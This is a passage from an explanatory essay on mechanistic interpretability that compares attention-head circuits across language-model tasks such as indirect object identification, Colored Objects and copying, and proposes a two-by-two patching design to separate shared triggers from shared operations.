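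The same contrast misses other heads. A Colored Objects prompt begins with a worked example, so phrases such as "What color is the" occur twice. Induction heads probably respond to those phrases too, but they do so in both runs, so the effect cancels out. The contrast also can't show what a head does before the second "Robert", where the previous-token heads in the IOI circuit act. Wang and colleagues could find those heads because they replaced every name in the sentence, including the first two.

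### Early heads and repeated tokens

Merullo and colleagues tested the early heads of GPT2-Medium on sequences of random tokens repeated in the same order. The early heads that matter most in both IOI and Colored Objects also behave as strong duplicate-token or induction heads on these sequences. Repetition alone is enough to activate them, as it is for the duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small.

Merullo and colleagues also study a greater-than task, with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the token "17" occurs twice. Induction heads 6.15, 7.2 and 9.9, which also contribute to IOI and Colored Objects, attend from the second "17" to the "32" that follows the first. They attribute this overlap to simple pattern matching and treat greater-than as a task with little in common with the other two.

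But the model needs the "32" to choose a later year, and patching shows that these heads help supply it. They find what followed an earlier occurrence of the same token, and the rest of the network uses the result. If this behaviour is incidental in greater-than, it is hard to see why similar behaviour by the early heads should count as reuse in Colored Objects.

Detecting a repeated word may be the operation that the tasks share, or a repeated word may activate a head whose output the model does not use for the task. Patching favours the first explanation for IOI and Colored Objects, because replacing the early heads' outputs changes the model's preference between the candidate answers, which would not happen if those outputs were unused.

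Wang and colleagues also tested what the early heads in GPT-2 small contribute. They replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences in which the repeated name had first appeared in the other position. This reduced the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the inhibition heads did. Outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position caused less than 8% of that fall. These heads therefore pass on the position of the earlier mention and very little about which name it was. Such a signal could work for objects as well as names, but Merullo and colleagues did not check whether the early heads write the same signal in Colored Objects.

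It also remains open whether Colored Objects needs the repeated word, because every question names the object with the same word as the list.

### Mover heads without a repeated word

Repetition explains much less about the mover heads. The prompt "The capital of France is" contains no repeated word, yet the seven heads in the world-capitals circuit include four movers from the IOI and Colored Objects circuits (16.2, 19.15, 20.6 and 20.12). The world-capitals circuit otherwise overlaps little with those two. Heads 15.14 and 17.4 also contribute, though less. These heads therefore don't need a repeated word to become active.

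The movers must produce something different here, because the answer, "Paris", does not appear earlier in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues draw on earlier work on factual recall, in which early MLP blocks add facts about France at the position of "France" and later heads extract the relevant one. Their patching results fit this account. The largest effect on the movers came through their values at the country's position, and those values depended mainly on early MLP blocks.

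The MLP blocks may already have written something close to "Paris", which the mover then only carries forward, much as it carries "blue". Or the mover's OV circuit may itself turn information about France into a higher score for "Paris", which would be a different mapping from copying. Patching was also unlikely to find an effect through the queries, even if other heads help direct the movers to the country. The prompts in each pair name different countries in the same position, so the movers have to attend to that position in both.

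A repeated word also can't explain why the inhibition heads are active in Colored Objects, because there they attend to colours that the test question has not repeated. The shared-trigger reading is therefore most plausible for the early heads, but for those heads it is hard to distinguish from the claim that the shared operation is detecting repetition.

### Repeating both names

If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about the person who should be the answer, such as "Matthew had a good day". GPT-2 small's logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the share of prompts on which it ranked the wrong name higher rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. The longer prompt was not the cause, because adding a sentence about the giver instead left the logit difference at 3.64 and the error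 rate at 0.4%.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) extended this by generating 200 prompts of each type and running the IOI circuit itself on them. The table gives the logit differences, with examples adapted to use the names Matthew and Robert, where the answer is always "Matthew".

| Type | Example | Full model | IOI circuit alone | Circuit divided by model |
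|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Matthew and Robert had fun. Robert gave a ring to | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | Matthew and Robert had fun. Matthew was happy. Robert gave a ring to | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | Matthew and Robert had fun. Matthew was happy. Matthew sat on a bench. Robert gave a ring to | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

Wang and colleagues summarised the IOI circuit as an algorithm that finds all the names, discards any that occur more than once, and outputs the one that remains. On DoubleIO prompts, both names repeat, so the algorithm discards both and leaves no answer. On TripleIO prompts, "Matthew" occurs three times and "Robert" twice, so a circuit that suppressed the most frequent name would output "Robert".

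The full model gets worse, but it still ranks the right name higher. Its logit difference of 2.12 means that it would give "Matthew" a probability of about 89% if only these two names were possible. The isolated circuit does better than the full model, even though it should have failed on these prompts.

### S2 hacking

The circuit succeeds because of how researchers test it. To run a circuit by itself, they replace the activations on every route outside it with averages. Only "Robert" is repeated in ordinary IOI prompts, so the original circuit includes routes from the second "Robert" into the duplicate-token heads but none from a second "Matthew". On a DoubleIO prompt, the test therefore removes the information that "Matthew" is repeated too. The inhibition heads receive information about only one repeated name, "Robert", and steer the mover heads away from it.

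Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after S2, the second mention of the subject (here "Robert"). They traced it by comparing attention in the isolated circuit and the full model. Inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "Robert" and the second "Matthew" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "Robert" as to "Matthew" in the circuit. Duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 are also biased toward "Robert" much more strongly in the circuit than in the full model.

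Inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9, by contrast, strongly favour "Robert" even in the full model, which may be why the model usually answers correctly.

S2 hacking is a general risk for transfer tests. A circuit for one task may succeed on another only because the test removed information that would have misled it, so success alone does not show that both tasks use the same algorithm. A score well above the full model's is a warning sign, but the same artefact could also raise a poor circuit's score to a plausible level.

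### New circuits with the same heads

Nainani and colleagues then asked how the full model handles the new prompts. They restored connections that the original test had removed, and found that restoring those from the second "Matthew" brought the circuit closest to the model. For DoubleIO, they added ten connections, two for each of the three duplicate-token heads and each of the two previous-token heads. For TripleIO, they added ten more from the third "Matthew".

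| | IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Connections | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Share of connections already in the IOI circuit | 100% | 92% | 85% |
| Circuit's logit difference | 3.12 | 1.62 | 0.97 |
| Share of the full model's logit difference | 90% | 77% | 79% |

They also repeated the path patching, working backwards from the output. The same movers and inhibition heads had the largest effects, and no other head had a large enough effect to be included in the circuit. The early heads now help the model at the second "Robert", but at the second "Matthew" they lead the inhibition heads to suppress the right answer.

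This is good evidence that the model applies one operation, detecting a repeated name, to whichever name is repeated, and that the result affects the answer even when this hurts performance. It is weaker evidence that the circuit generalises to new problems. Each DoubleIO prompt is an ordinary IOI prompt with a sentence added in the middle, so complete overlap in heads is not very surprising. "Robert" is also repeated in every prompt, so the study can't show which heads the model would need without repetition.

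It is still unclear how the model selects between two repeated names. Order matters, because the full model's logit difference on DoubleIO is 2.83 when the right name comes first and 1.20 when it comes second. Previous-token head 2.2, whose attention averages about 0.57 to the name mentioned first and about 0.26 to the other, seems to be involved. Nainani and colleagues regard this head as a decision point but leave the details to future work. In their example prompts, the giver is also the last name mentioned, so the model might suppress the most recent repeated name. Prompts that put the misleading repetition after the giver's second mention would help test this.

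### One circuit from two tasks

So far, each circuit has come from prompts of one type. If a set of prompts engages several mechanisms, the standard method may merge them into one circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested this by mixing tasks. One mixture combined addition with entity binding, in which the prompt lists the item in each box and the model must name the item in one of them. The table shows how much of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's performance each circuit reproduced, where 1 is a perfect match with the full model and 0 is no better than the contrast prompt.

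| Prompts used to find the circuit | Addition | Entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Of the connections in the circuit from the mixture, 15% appear only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 28% in both, and 2% in neither, even though the circuit looks like one mechanism that handles both tasks. A high score therefore doesn't show that all the components of a circuit work together. Two tasks could also share a head that matters for only some of the prompts in each.

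The study also indirectly tests the repeated-word explanation. Like IOI, its sequence-completion task repeats names, because the model has to continue a repeated list of them. The contrast prompts in both tasks break the repetition. In GPT-2 small, sequence-completion circuits reproduced almost none of the model's performance on nearly all the IOI prompts, and IOI circuits did equally badly on sequence completion. A common trigger is therefore not enough to make two circuits interchangeable. However, the study compared connections between components, so the circuits may still share some early heads.

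### Circuits for variants of one task

The researchers then wrote 32 variants of four tasks: seven of IOI, 17 of entity binding, five of addition and three of sequence completion. The variants changed the wording, the number of items or the kind of item, but not the rule that determines the answer. Across three models, this gave 136 pairs to compare.

| Does each variant's circuit work on the other variant? | Pairs | Median overlap in connections |
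|---|---|---|
| Yes, in both directions | 43 | 0.54 |
| In one direction only | 86 | 0.55 |
| In neither direction | 7 | 0.45 |

Four of the seven complete failures involve IOI. The seven pairs still share many connections, with a median Jaccard overlap of 0.45, not far below the 0.54 for pairs that transfer both ways. The researchers conclude that one task can involve several mechanisms. The seven failures are the best evidence for this, because a one-way transfer may only mean that one circuit contains everything the other needs and more.

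One IOI variant inserts a sentence that repeats the right name, much as DoubleIO does. GPT-2 small's accuracy was 68.4% on this variant, compared with about 99% on ordinary IOI prompts, while the two larger models scored close to 100%. The contrast prompt replaces only the second mention of the giver's name. The inserted repetition comes earlier, so the model processes it identically in both runs, and a head's activity there cannot add to its score. The scores would therefore not reflect the routes that Nainani and colleagues found necessary for DoubleIO.

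### A common core for copying

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found the reverse problem, in which circuits look different although the mechanism appears to be the same. Their task is pure copying. A prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten distractors and then the same five words again, and the model must predict the target. Only the words vary across the five conditions. Four conditions each use words from one band of training-data frequency, and the fifth mixes the bands. The contrast prompt removes the repetition by replacing the second run of five words with random ones.

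The study extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, with three independent extractions for each model and condition. The method removed connections whose loss made little difference to the model's predictions. In Pythia-1.4B, pairs of circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.37, compared with 0.39 for pairs from the same band. Most of the variation therefore came from the extraction, so the low overlap between bands does not show that the model copies rare and common words differently.

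To test whether the remaining differences matter, they started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one band's circuit. Across the five models, these additions helped other bands 81–97% as much as the band they came from. Connections present in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

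The common core contains the heads one would expect for copying. In Pythia-1.4B, it includes all 25 heads that attend strongly from the last position to the target. Connections specific to one band more often involve heads that attend to the start of the text or spread their attention widely.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also moved the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands, and the four larger models then gave the source prompt's answer in at least 94% of cases. This worked best in late layers, where the residual stream may just carry the finished answer, so the transfer of connections is better evidence that the mechanism is the same.

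The two studies interpret low overlap differently. In the first, the pairs for which transfer failed in both directions had the lowest median overlap, and on entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B, overlap and transfer both weakened as the positions of the requested items moved further apart. The researchers therefore take low overlap as supporting evidence for different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues reject that inference when overlap is the only evidence, because their circuits were largely interchangeable at an overlap of 0.37. These conclusions are compatible. The first study mostly varied the structure of the prompts, while the second varied only the vocabulary, so it is plausible that only the first found real differences. Some of the first study's failed transfers might also reflect incomplete circuits, because Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits from EAP-IG, the method it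 used, recovered little accuracy at the sizes that worked for their own method.

### The same repetition with a different operation

Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case with two mechanisms to check that the test does not always find just one. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cue tokens. After the first cue, the model must find the earlier occurrence of the last token and copy the token that followed it. After the second, it must ignore the earlier text and answer from a memorised table. Two prompts can be identical except for the cue, so both contain the same repetition, but it is useful only after the first cue.

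Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing the attention heads above the first layer damaged copying but spared the memorised answers, and removing the MLP blocks in the same layers did the opposite. The researchers then extracted circuits from those six.

Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, and circuits for different rules by 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes. Adding the components specific to one rule didn't help with the other. So a repeated token doesn't necessarily make the two circuits similar when the contrast prompts measure what each answer depends on. However, these are tiny models trained on two cleanly separated rules, and a language model may not separate its operations as cleanly.

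### A two-by-two design

The missing comparison for IOI and Colored Objects varies the repetition and the operation independently. Suppose a researcher has found a head in both circuits and patches it on four sets of prompts like these:

| Set | Prompt | Answer | Change in the contrast prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, repeated word | The pencil is blue and the cup is red. The colour of the pencil is | blue | the last "pencil" becomes "cup" |
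| Colour, no repeated word | The pencil is blue and the cup is red. The colour of the thing for writing is | blue | "writing" becomes "drinking" |
| Use, repeated word | The pencil is blue and the cup is red. A pencil is used for | writing | the last "pencil" becomes "cup" |
| Use, no repeated word | The spoon is blue and the plate is red. A pencil is used for | writing | "pencil" becomes "cup" |

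The colour prompts require the model to find an object in the text and report its colour. The use prompts require general knowledge, and their first sentence is irrelevant. Each contrast changes one word and reverses the answer. Words such as "the" and "is" recur in all four sets, but they appear in both runs and cancel out.

The next table uses invented numbers to illustrate what each reading predicts. Each number is the percentage of the logit difference lost when the researcher patches the head. The last column shows an unrelated task, included to check for generic components.

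| Reading | Colour, repeated | Colour, not repeated | Use, repeated | Use, not repeated | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared operation: finding the object described | 40 | 37 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Shared operation: detecting a repeated word | 40 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Shared trigger | 40 | 4 | 35 | 3 | 1 |
| Several operations | 40 | 37 | 30 | 31 | 1 |
| Generic component | 40 | 37 | 30 | 31 | 28 |

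All five rows start with the same 40, which is all that an ordinary patching experiment on Colored Objects would measure. To separate the two rows in which the effect depends on repetition, the researcher can ask whether repetition matters more for colours than for uses:

$$I=(C_{\text{rep}}-C_{\text{no}})-(U_{\text{rep}}-U_{\text{no}})$$

$C$ and $U$ are the losses on the colour and use prompts, each measured with and without a repeated word. If the model uses the detected repetition only to find a colour, $I=(40-4)-(2-2)=36$. If the head has a similar effect on both tasks when a word is repeated, $I=(40-4)-(35-3)=4$. The second result could occur if the head also carried the identity of the repeated word to the end of the prompt, where it would influence any answer that depended on that word.

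The researcher should also record how much the head's output changes between each prompt and its contrast. In the second row, repetition would probably activate the head and change its output on the use prompts with a repeated word, even though the answer hardly depends on that output. A comparison of attention patterns would then count the head as shared between the colour and use tasks, but patching would not.

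The design works only if the model can answer all four kinds of prompt. GPT2-Medium gets about half of the Colored Objects prompts right, so the researcher would probably need a more capable model and would have to trace its circuits anew. The researcher should use many objects and swap the order of the two in half of the prompts, so that a preference for the first or last colour can't produce the result. The reworded questions are harder because the model has to match "writing" to "pencil" by meaning. If an early head loses its effect on these questions while accuracy stays high, the model has another way to find the object, and the head's place in the original circuit depended on the wording.

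The mover heads would probably show the pattern in the fourth row, because some of them also contribute to recalling capitals. That pattern doesn't prove that a head performs several operations, because a head that simply moves whatever answer earlier components have prepared would produce the same numbers. Distinguishing the two would require comparing what the head reads and writes in each task.
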